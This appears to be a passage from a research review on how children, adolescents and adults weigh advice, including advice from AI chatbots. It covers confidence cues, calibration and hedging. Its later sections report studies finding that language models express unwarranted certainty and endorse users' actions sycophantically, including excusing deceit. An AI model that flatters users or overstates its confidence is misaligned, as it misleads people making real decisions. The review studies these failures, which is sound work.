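Moses‐Payne and colleagues found that the youngest group switched to the advice more often than either group of adolescents, by about half a standard deviation. The youngest group also switched about as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so they gained little from it. Adolescents switched less often but more selectively, so they must have followed misleading advice less. There was no clear difference between the two adolescent groups in how often or how selectively they switched.

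The evidence that adolescents were more selective is modest. The trend across ages was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but when the researchers compared pairs of groups, only the difference between ages 8–9 and 12–13 passed the usual threshold, and barely. Each participant had roughly eight disagreements in which the advisor was right and eight in which the advisor was wrong, so individual scores must have been noisy.

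### Knowing when you might be wrong

To take advice selectively, a person needs some sense of which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. Moses‐Payne and colleagues measured this ability, called metacognition, by checking how well each participant's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the participant could tell the colours apart. A score of 1 means confidence tracks accuracy as well as it could. Both adolescent groups scored higher than the children and about the same as each other.

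Metacognition is different from general confidence. The 12- and 13-year-olds were the most confident group but no more accurate than the others, and they took advice about as often as the 16- and 17-year-olds. The youngest and oldest groups were equally confident on average, yet the youngest took more advice, so average confidence can't explain the age differences in this experiment.

Moses‐Payne and colleagues then tested whether metacognition could explain the link between age and resistance to false advice. People with better metacognition resisted false advice better, even after the researchers accounted for age. When they accounted for metacognition, the link between age and resistance shrank from 0.21 to 0.15 in standardised units and was no longer statistically significant. They call this full mediation, meaning that metacognition accounts for the whole effect of age. But 0.15 is about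 70% of the original link, and it may have lost significance only because the sample was small. The researchers note that such analyses often need very large samples, and that studies following the same children over time would be more convincing.

Metacognition probably explains part of the difference, and beliefs about the advisor may explain some of the rest. The instructions described the advisor as usually right but "only human". The researchers suggest that adolescents may have taken this to mean helpful but fallible, while children assumed that the advice was highly reliable.

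Moses‐Payne and colleagues connect their results to the law on when a person can make their own decisions, for instance about medical treatment. One legal test is whether the person can weigh information from different sources, which includes weighing advice against their own confidence. The experiment suggests that much of this ability is in place by age 12 or 13, at least for the task it used, which was judging aliens.

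Skill at judging one's own perception may not carry over to life choices. The team reviews research which found that people who are good at judging their own perception aren't necessarily good at judging their own memory. A sixteen-year-old who can tell when they have miscounted aliens may still not know how unreliable their beliefs about drop-out rates are.

### Peers, older adults and machines

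In *Consider the Source*, Lourenco, Decker and colleagues (2015) found that teenagers followed adults' advice more than their peers', contrary to what the researchers had expected. They analysed data from 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 25 adults aged 18 to 30, who repeatedly chose between pairs of coloured treasure chests. One chest in each pair paid out more often, and participants could learn which by trial and error.

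For two of the four pairs, participants also saw a photograph of a supposed earlier player, who recommended the worse chest. One of these advisors was about the participant's age and the other looked about 43. The researchers used false advice because good advice and experience would have led participants to the same chest, making their effects impossible to separate.

Before seeing any results, participants followed the advice 74% of the time, with no significant difference between age groups or advisors. They then made 60 choices for each pair and saw whether each choice was right. In a final test without feedback, the older adult's advice still shifted choices by about 8 percentage points, while the peer's had no detectable effect. This was true of both adolescents and adults. Yet 35 of the 40 participants who answered questions afterwards had come to doubt both advisors, so the older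 adult's advice seems to have kept influencing participants after they stopped believing it.

Adolescents felt more similar to the peer than to the older adult, but this didn't make the peer more persuasive. Lourenco and colleagues suggest that teenagers may see peers as experts on social life and older adults as knowledgeable more generally.

The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect differences between adolescents and adults smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Participants also had many chances to discover that the advice was bad, which someone choosing a degree does not have.

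*Social learning across adolescence* (Hofmans and van den Bos, 2022) offers a way to reconcile this result with teenagers' reputation for following their friends. It distinguishes informational influence, in which people use what others know, from normative influence, in which they go along with others to be accepted or avoid being left out. Lourenco's participants had nothing to gain socially by following a stranger's tip, so the experiment mostly tested informational influence, whereas a teenager who takes up smoking with friends is responding to both.

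Research on peer pressure may be a poor guide to how much teenagers will defer to AI, because a chatbot can't exclude them from a group of friends. In studies of risk-taking that Moses‐Payne and colleagues cite, peers influenced adolescents more than adults or computers did. But a young person who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job usually wants information, which a chatbot can supply, so the lack of social pressure matters less.

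Neither experiment included a machine advisor. The nearest comparison is an earlier study from the same group as Lourenco's, in which false advice appeared on a screen with no source. According to Lourenco and colleagues, it didn't bias the learning of children and adolescents, although similar advice has biased adults. That is evidence that young people don't believe everything they read on a screen, but anonymous text in a learning game is very different from a chatbot that answers their questions. An experiment would have to give children, adolescents and adults the same advice from a person and from a machine to show whether the source matters more at some ages.

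### Younger and older adults

Most research on advice has compared adults. In their meta-analysis, Bailey and colleagues expected the weight of advice (WOA) to fall from early childhood through adolescence and rise again after 65. They found no effect of age, but their data could hardly have revealed this pattern. They compared the average ages of whole samples, which hides differences within each sample, and only one of the studies included a group over 65. In that study, which asked people to estimate rents, WOA was 0.43 among 57 students (average age 19.5) and 0.58 among 56 older people (average age 72). The meta-analysis therefore suggests that age makes little difference between about 18 and 65, but it doesn't settle what happens at younger or older ages.

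In the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice on personal problems, older participants seemed less likely to follow the advice. Luettgau and colleagues grouped participants into age bands and estimated how the odds of following the advice changed from each band to the next. The coefficient was −0.08, with a plausible range from −0.16 to −0.01.

This coefficient, −0.08, is on a logarithmic scale and means that the odds of following the advice fall by about 8% with each older age band. Since 75.6% of people followed the advice on average, that is a drop of about 1.5 percentage points per band, with a range from about 0.2 to 3 points. The bands the researchers mention, such as 36–45 and 56–65, cover ten years. If the others are similar, adults under 26 would have followed the advice about 6 points more often than people aged 56 to 65. By the same calculation, religious people followed it about 9 points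 more often than non-religious people.

The researchers fitted a single trend to all ages, so the result doesn't show that people aged 18 to 25 stand out from those a little older. It also relies on participants' own reports. Luettgau and colleagues point out that younger people may have brought problems that were easier to give practical advice about, or may have talked to the chatbot in ways that got them better advice. Either could lead them to follow more of the advice without being more deferential.

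Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, measured deference more directly, though with simpler AI. In August 2023 they asked 216 British adults, aged 34 on average, to judge from a list of facts whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won at home. When a participant's answer differed from a machine-learning model's, the participant saw the model's answer and could switch to it. Participants switched in 45% of these cases. The switch rate fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age, so the estimated rate for a 60-year-old is about 14 points lower than for a 20-year-old.

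The topic of the question mattered more than age. People switched about 18 points more often on the medical questions than on the football ones, which matches the difference associated with a 50-year age gap. The researchers also explored age as one of about a dozen personal characteristics without making specific predictions, and such analyses often find a few links by chance.

Even if the age trend is real, the younger participants weren't necessarily too trusting. When the model and a participant disagreed, the model was right 62% of the time. After seeing its advice, participants were right in only 47% of these cases, so they would have done much better by following it every time. The younger participants, who switched to the model's answer more often, were probably closer to the ideal level of deference.

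Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found a difference in the other direction. They gave 130 people in Japan two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants judged whether it was appropriate to pull a switch that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person, and whether it was appropriate to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Each participant then read a counterargument ChatGPT had written against their answer, and answered again.

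In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants reversed their judgment, and 37% did in the footbridge dilemma. The 74 participants aged 65 to 83 tended to reverse more often than the 56 aged 19 to 28. The older group's ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma.

The study was too small to measure the difference in reversals well. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as one between 50% and 78%. They also had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some people may have changed their minds just from thinking again. The younger participants were all university students, whereas the older ones had varied educations, so the groups differed in education as well as age.

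| Source | Ages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses‐Payne and colleagues | 8–9, 12–13 and 16–17 | Switching to advice in a game | Children switched more often and less selectively |
| Lourenco and colleagues | 12–17 and 18–30 | Lasting effect of false advice | No detectable difference |
| Bailey and colleagues | Mostly adults under 65 | Weight of advice (WOA) | No detectable difference |
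| Luettgau and colleagues | Adults | Self-reported following of AI advice | About 1.5 points lower per age band |
| Kornowicz and Thommes | Adults, average 34 | Switching to AI advice | 0.36 points lower per year of age |
| Tamura and colleagues | 19–28 and 65–83 | Change after an AI counterargument | Older group changed more |

These results could all be true if people become slightly less receptive to advice between youth and middle age and more receptive in old age. Bailey and colleagues expected the rise in old age, but not a fall earlier in adulthood. The large differences between the tasks may explain the pattern just as well, since following a health tip, accepting a model's diagnosis and giving in to an argument about killing someone are different kinds of deference.

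### Age or generation?

A 20-year-old in the UK trial, held in July 2025, was born around 2005, and a 60-year-old around 1965. If the 20-year-old is more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, this could be because people become more sceptical as they get older, or because people born around 2005 are more receptive to AI and will stay that way. A study at a single point in time can't separate these explanations, because everyone of the same age was born at about the same time.

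Suppose that 80% of 20-year-olds and 74% of 60-year-olds follow a chatbot's advice. If aging causes this gap, the share among today's 20-year-olds will fall to 74% by the time they are 60. If the gap is between generations, their share will stay at 80%, and the average for all adults will rise as older generations die.

Repeating the survey every few years would help less than one might think, because chatbots and public opinion about them would also change between surveys. Suppose that the share who follow advice depends on three steady trends:

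share following = a × age + b × birth year + c × survey year + a constant

A person's age plus their birth year equals the survey year, give or take a few months. Researchers could therefore add any amount to the per-year effects of age and birth year, subtract the same amount from the effect of survey year, and get the same predictions. However much data they collect, they can't tell which set of values is right without an assumption from outside the data, for example that ageing makes no difference between 30 and 50.

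Generational differences are a less likely explanation for the results of the alien game, because its participants were born within about nine years of each other and Moses‐Payne and colleagues published their results more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Future studies of children may have more trouble separating the effects of age from those of generation. A child who is eight in 2026 can barely remember a world without chatbots, while a seventeen-year-old was already at secondary school when they appeared.

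Growing up with AI may not make young people trust it more. Common Sense Media's *Teens, Trust, and Technology in the Age of AI* reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 18, in which over a third said that fake content online had misled them. About six in ten doubted that technology companies would put teenagers' wellbeing ahead of profit, and nearly half lacked confidence in the companies to make responsible decisions about AI. These figures cover the whole age range, so they don't show whether younger teenagers are more trusting than older ones. They also don't show whether teenagers defer to AI, since someone can distrust a company and still follow its chatbot's advice.

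### What else could explain the differences

Researchers can't assign people an age, but they can measure, and sometimes change, things that tend to differ between ages. Maturation is the best-supported explanation for the difference between children and adolescents. It is a weaker explanation for differences among adults, because researchers found no clear change between ages 12 and 17 in the alien game, or between adolescents and young adults in the treasure game.

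Younger people use chatbots more, and in the UK trial, people with more chatbot experience were more likely to follow the advice. But the age difference remained when Luettgau and colleagues took experience into account, so experience is unlikely to explain all of it. Their measure was also fairly crude, since it recorded how often people used chatbots but not what for. Other studies did not find that more experience went with more deference. In Tamura's study, neither experience with language models nor general trust in AI predicted who would reverse their judgment. In Fu and Hanaki's experiments in Osaka, students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in earlier sessions, although they were using it much more.

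Confidence in one's own answer is the most consistent predictor of how adults respond to AI advice. In Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, a 10-point rise in confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the switch rate by about 5 percentage points, as much as being 14 years older did. Tamura's participants were also more likely to reverse a judgment when they were unsure of it or had found it difficult. If young people are less sure of their answers to questions about work or money, they may defer more for that reason alone. But confidence doesn't fully explain the age trend that Kornowicz and Thommes found, because they had adjusted for it.

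**Cognitive resources.** People may accept a chatbot's conclusion to save themselves the effort of weighing an argument, a use of outside help that psychologists call cognitive offloading. Tamura and colleagues expected this to be more common among older people with lower scores on a standard intelligence test, and in the footbridge dilemma these participants were more likely to move towards the counterargument. Intelligence seems to matter less among the young. It was unrelated to how much advice people took in the alien game and to how far the advice swayed them in the treasure game.

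Hofmans and van den Bos argue that the less certain people are of their beliefs, the more new information should change their minds. They give the example of a novice making soup, who has good reason to take a tip that a professional cook would ignore. The formula for the best weight on advice gives the same result. Suppose a chatbot's estimates of graduate pay are typically off by 10,000. A seventeen-year-old whose own guesses are typically off by 15,000 should give the chatbot's estimate a weight of 15² / (15² + 10²), or about 0.7. A careers adviser whose guesses are typically off by only 5,000 should give it 5² / (5² + 10²), or 0.2. The seventeen-year-old should defer more than three times as much, but so should a person of any age who knows as little.

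Lack of knowledge also limits how much metacognition can help. Kornowicz and Thommes's participants did little better than guessing before they saw any advice, with only 55% of their answers right. Their final accuracy on each kind of question was almost exactly what it would have been if they had switched answers at random equally often. They were adults, so their metacognition should have been fully developed, but they seem to have known too little to tell which of their answers were wrong. The adolescents in the alien game could be selective because they had seen the aliens for themselves, but a young person choosing a first career has much less experience of the options.

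None of these studies measured how much participants of different ages knew about the subject, so differences in knowledge are a plausible but untested explanation. Researchers could test it by giving half of the participants in each age group relevant facts, such as typical entry grades and salaries, before they make a first estimate and see a chatbot's. If the age difference in the weight of advice (WOA) were smaller among those who had seen the facts, that would suggest young people's greater deference is partly a sensible response to knowing less.

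## How do confidence signals change the weight of advice?

Young people who know little about a subject have good reason to defer to an advisor who knows more, but they can rarely check how much the advisor knows. They often have to go by how sure the advisor sounds and how sure they feel themselves. Experiments with human advisors show that advisors who express more confidence have more influence, at least until people see them make mistakes. When a chatbot's wording matches the model's uncertainty, readers can better tell which answers to doubt, but there is little evidence so far that this improves their decisions.

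### How much each side's confidence should matter

In the salary example, the best weight was 0.8 for a chatbot typically off by 5,000 and 0.2 for one typically off by 20,000. A single chatbot might be off by 5,000 on nurses' pay and by 20,000 on game designers' pay, and the student can weight each answer properly only if the chatbot's wording shows the difference. The student's own confidence matters in the same way. If the student's mother is a nurse, and the student's guess about nurses' pay is off by about 5,000 instead of the usual 10,000, the best weight on the chatbot's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

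When the advice is a choice between two answers, the student's confidence and the chatbot's can be combined as odds. Say the student is 70% sure that a course leads to a professional licence and the chatbot is 80% sure that it doesn't. If they reached their views independently, the odds that the chatbot is right are (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7), or about 1.7 to 1. The student should switch, but be only 63% sure of the new answer. If the chatbot were only 60% sure, the student should keep the original answer, but with confidence reduced from 70% to 61%.

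Both calculations assume that the advisor is calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. A calibrated advisor who is "80% sure" of many answers is right about 80% of them. For any other advisor, the calculations should use how often that advisor has been right when claiming to be that sure.

### An advisor who is always 90% sure

Suppose an advisor answers ten factual questions about university courses, says "90% sure" each time, and gets six right. A student who would get seven right alone, and is 70% sure of each of their own answers, believes the advisor's figure and adopts all ten of the advisor's answers. The student expects nine to be right but gets six, one fewer than without advice.

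Suppose a student would get seven of ten questions right alone, and an advisor would get six right. If the advisor said "60% sure" each time, the wording would be calibrated, but the student would keep their own answers and the advice would contribute nothing. The advice becomes useful when the wording also separates good answers from bad ones. If the advisor is "nearly certain" of five answers, all of them right, and "guessing" at the other five, of which one is right, the student can adopt the first five and trust their own judgment on the rest. That gives about 8.5 right answers on average.

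Confidence also affects whether people check advice. Another student doesn't know the answers, and can either accept each one or spend five hours confirming it with the university. Accepting a wrong answer would waste 20 hours of work on an application. If every answer is marked "90% sure", accepting one seems to risk only two hours on average, so the student checks nothing and loses 80 hours to the four wrong answers. If every answer is marked "60% sure", the expected loss is eight hours per answer, so the student spends 50 hours checking all ten. With the more varied wording, the student spends 25 hours checking only the five guesses.

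An advisor who really was right 90% of the time would answer six or fewer of ten questions correctly only about 1.3% of the time. Ten questions are therefore enough to raise serious doubts about this advisor, if the student learns the correct answers.

### Confident people and their mistakes

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) called this shortcut the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and thought that advisor knew more.

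Mistakes can reverse the preference for confident advisors. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. As The Psychologist describes one of their experiments, people first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more believable. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the less confident one more believable. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume confidence is justified until they see evidence about an advisor's calibration.

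*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested when people stop relying on that presumption. Over 90% of participants were students, and 92% were aged 18 to 35, so the study provides fairly direct evidence about young adults. Participants guessed people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an advisor they thought had seen a full-length picture, and guessed again. Some advisors were on average 95% confident and others 30%. The researchers varied confidence and accuracy separately, so a confident advisor was no more likely to be right.

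The second of the two studies varied what its 377 participants could learn about the advisor. When participants learned after each photograph how close the advisor had been, the weight of advice (WOA) was 0.82 for accurate advisors and 0.53 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference. When participants learned nothing about accuracy, WOA was 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for unconfident ones.

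A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Confident advisors again had more influence than unconfident ones (0.77 against 0.54). Only 35% of people with a confident advisor bought any feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Overconfident advisors may therefore go undetected because people are less likely to buy the feedback that would expose them.

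Advice on life choices is closest to the last two conditions, because feedback is hard to get or arrives years later. Relying on an advisor's confidence is sensible when there is nothing else to go on, but only if confident advisors are usually more accurate. Evidence about calibration may not be enough to help people who are distracted. In a further study by Tenney and colleagues, adults doing a second task at the same time went back to favouring whoever was most confident overall.

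### What readers infer from a chatbot's explanation

A language model has two kinds of confidence signal, its wording and its internal probabilities. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can extract the probability it assigned to its chosen answer relative to the other options. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared the two signals in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), using GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on exam-style questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

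In one study, 301 American adults (median age 34) saw AI models' answers with explanations, but not the models' internal probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. On exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence estimate | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one |
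|---|---|---|
| The model's internal probabilities | 10–15 points | 75–78% |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 17–29 points | 59–60% |
| People reading wording matched to the internal probabilities | 11–23 points | 65–69% |

The ranges cover the three models, and guessing would give 50% in the last column. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much information that their explanations did not convey.

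People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. For GPT-3.5, the researchers compared long explanations (typically 115 words), short ones (34 words) and bare statements of the answer and the model's confidence (about 9 words across all models). A student who asks a chatbot about a career usually gets several paragraphs, and may take the detail as a sign of reliability.

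For the matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with variations on "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each participant saw one version per question. The researchers then analysed only the cases in which the version matched the model's internal probability, so they simulated a well-calibrated chatbot rather than building one. They also chose the cut-offs between the three levels that worked best in the same data, which probably makes the results look a little too good. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the gap for GPT-3.5 was 20 points instead of 15, which is still smaller than the 26 points for ordinary explanations.

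Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Someone choosing a degree can ask the university, but the experiments didn't test whether doubt makes people do so.

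The three models are old, but there is still reason to doubt the confidence that models express. When the model tested in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time in numbers. A stated "90% sure" therefore does not report the model's internal probability, and it may be less trustworthy than a vague phrase. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links a model's reported confidence more to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

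Training is one likely cause of chatbots' confident tone. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people who rate text for this purpose are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues add that readers take a plain statement with no hedge as a confident one.

### Does hedging help?

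By 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...", according to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026).

The same phrase can also carry different weight in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people difficult geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on about 65% of strongly worded answers and a smaller share of hedged ones. But those who spoke Japanese relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, where hedging is routine, than in English.

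Rathi and colleagues describe this as a high risk of over-reliance because GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of its strongly worded answers to a separate set of questions. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Kiribati has good reason to give a lot of weight to an advisor who is right 85% of the time. The 65% figure is better evidence that strong wording influences people than that it misleads them.

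Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed signals. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw a single uncertainty score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the answer with its less certain words highlighted.

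Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People may have treated a detailed account of the AI's uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

Hedging can also make people reject good advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedges made people less confident in answers and less willing to accept them, but did not make people more accurate. If right and wrong answers carry the same hedges, people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people used an underconfident AI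 less, and it improved their accuracy less.

Hedges therefore need to appear mainly on wrong answers, and people also need a better source to turn to. *Referential Uncertainty* describes another experiment, in which an AI's confidence scores failed to improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more elaborate displays led people to follow advice more often but not to judge it better.

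### What AI advice does to people's own confidence

Kornowicz and Thommes found that people who are surer of their own answers defer less. Deferring less protects them from bad advice only if their confidence is justified, and AI advice can change how confident they feel.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it expressed low certainty (about 5.6). The effect is small, and some of it may be reasonable if the AI was more accurate when it was more certain.

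*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some people to receive AI advice. Receiving it raised their confidence in the AI but had no effect on their average self-confidence. People who relied on the advice more gained confidence in both the AI and themselves, but they chose how much to rely on it, so the advice may not have caused the gain.

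AI may have a stronger effect on people's willingness to admit they have no answer. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer difficult questions. Those without AI declined 36% and 44% of the time in two comparisons, while those who could consult an AI hardly ever did. The effect persisted when the advice was wrong and when people were paid for accuracy. For a young person with no view on which career to choose, "I don't know yet" may be the most accurate answer, and a ready reply from a chatbot could make it harder to stay with that answer.

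### Showing how accurate the advisor is

A track record may be more useful than stated confidence, because it doesn't depend on the advisor's opinion of itself. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge-advisor experiment with advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. When the researchers gave explicit accuracy figures, participants used advice from every source more, especially from the more accurate ones.

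This seems to conflict with the finding of Zonca and colleagues that accuracy figures didn't improve people's weighting of advice overall. But their participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they may have learned little from the figures. The two results also concern different things, since people can give more weight to better advisors, as Cillo's participants did, and still adjust much less than they should. If showing a figure makes people rely more on every source, some may give even more weight to advice they already overweight.

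A single accuracy figure for a chatbot would also average over very different questions. A chatbot that gets 95% of entry requirements right might be much worse at predicting which jobs will exist in ten years.

### Do young people read confidence differently?

Price and Stone's students and most of Sah's participants were young adults, so there is direct evidence that this age group responds to confidence in human advisors. Children have been tested too. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney and colleagues told 5- and 6-year-olds and adults about two witnesses who disagreed over which boy had hit a ball through a window. One was sure of everything, including that the ball was red. The other was equally sure about the boy but thought that "maybe" the ball was blue. When participants learned that the ball was white, adults switched to the witness who had hedged, but the children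 still believed the one who had been sure of everything.

Children judge confidence better when they can see why it is unjustified. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, tested 662 children aged 3 to 12 with videos of people naming the contents of closed boxes. From about age 4, children preferred a confident person who had looked inside to an equally confident one who hadn't. But even 7- and 8-year-olds did not favor a person who hesitated for good reason over one who hesitated after seeing the answer. A chatbot has no visible equivalent of looking inside the box, so young children may find its justified hedges especially hard to appreciate.

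From about age 8, children can combine conflicting opinions. In an experiment described in *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025), 92 children aged 5 to 10 heard two witnesses to a monster's misdeed. Children of all ages tended to believe the more confident witness. When the two disagreed with equal confidence, children aged 8 and over were more likely to pick a suspect midway between the two descriptions.

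There is much less evidence about adolescents and chatbots. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 students aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots, with a setting that ranged from hedged answers to direct assertions. Those aged 10 to 13 chose higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18, and older students more often linked trust to openness about limits. However, the two groups had only 24 and 15 students, and designing a confident chatbot doesn't show that a student would believe one. Ozturk and colleagues also cite an experiment in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty.

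None of these experiments compared how adolescents and adults respond to the same confident or hedged AI advice. Adolescents probably use confidence as a cue, since both younger children and young adults do. By about 12, they are also better than younger children at judging when their own answers may be wrong, which should help them resist a confident but mistaken advisor. But they may know too little about careers or treatments to notice the mistakes that would reveal overconfidence. It is still unknown whether a sixteen-year-old takes "I'm not sure, but..." as honesty, incompetence or politeness.

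### Confidence about what someone values

An advisor can be 90% sure that a course includes a work placement, and a phone call can settle whether it does. It is much less clear what being 90% sure that someone should study law would mean. Calibration requires many answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and there is no record of how often an advisor was right about how much a student should care about pay, prestige or living near home.

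Confidence figures can help students with factual questions about a course, such as their chance of getting a place or of being satisfied with the course at graduation. Even a calibrated prediction of satisfaction doesn't settle which course to choose, because a student may prefer a demanding career that they expect to enjoy less. If a chatbot recommends law because it assumes salary matters most, but the student cares more about free evenings, a higher confidence figure gives the student no reason to follow the recommendation.

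## Do warmth and flattery raise an AI advisor's influence?

A chatbot can gain influence by being warm or flattering, as well as by sounding certain. When a chatbot takes their side, adults trust it more and say they are more willing to act on its advice. The evidence that flattery changes what they choose is mixed, and flattery may mainly make them surer of what they already wanted. In adolescents, researchers have measured little beyond how much they like and trust the chatbot.

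### Agreement, liking and tailoring

Suppose a student who is thinking of leaving a nursing course asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot might agree that leaving is right, which strengthens what the student already wanted. It might be so kind that the student comes to like and trust it, and gives more weight to whatever it recommends next. Or it might tailor its advice to what it knows about the student's grades, money and family.

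Only tailoring improves the advice. If the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with a plan to stay, its agreement is no evidence that the student should leave. Kindness makes the student give the advice more weight without making it more reliable. In the salary example, if the student and the chatbot are both typically off by 10,000, the ideal weight on the chatbot's estimates is 0.5. If liking the chatbot pushes that weight to 0.9, the student's typical error rises from about 7,100 to 9,100. The same liking would help a student who had been giving the chatbot a weight of only 0.1, but by luck, since the chatbot would be no more accurate.

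Good tailoring makes a chatbot's advice more accurate for a particular student, so the advice deserves more influence. This may be why people in the UK trial followed advice slightly more often when the chatbot had their personal details. But personalisation may also make chatbots more sycophantic, according to evidence cited in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

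### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known study of sycophantic advice appeared in the journal Science in March 2026. An earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the difference as 49% in the published version, which combines these requests with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

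The researchers chose 2,000 forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including deceitful and illegal ones. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship.

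The rates for general advice and harmful actions count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. For general advice, a typical model gave 885 such answers to 3,027 requests, so most answers did neither. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, but newer models don't seem to be very different. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend since 2024.

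### Conviction and willingness to make amends

Cheng's team then ran two experiments with 1,604 adults, whose average age was in the mid to late thirties. (The published version has more than 2,400 participants.) In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which forum users had judged them in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds.

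| Difference when the AI took the user's side | Imagined dispute | Own past conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (seven-point scale) | +2.0 points | +1.0 point |
| Willingness to make amends, such as apologising (seven-point scale) | −1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

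People described both chatbots as objective about equally often, so they don't seem to have noticed that one was biased in their favour.

These differences are hard to attribute to flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't ask what participants thought beforehand or include a group that got no advice, so flattery could have raised people's conviction, criticism could have lowered it, or both could have happened. People's preference for a chatbot that excuses them over one that condemns them is also unsurprising.

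### Flattery compared with neutral advice or none

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, but they were not significantly more certain of their views. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, and slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.5 against 5.7 out of 7).

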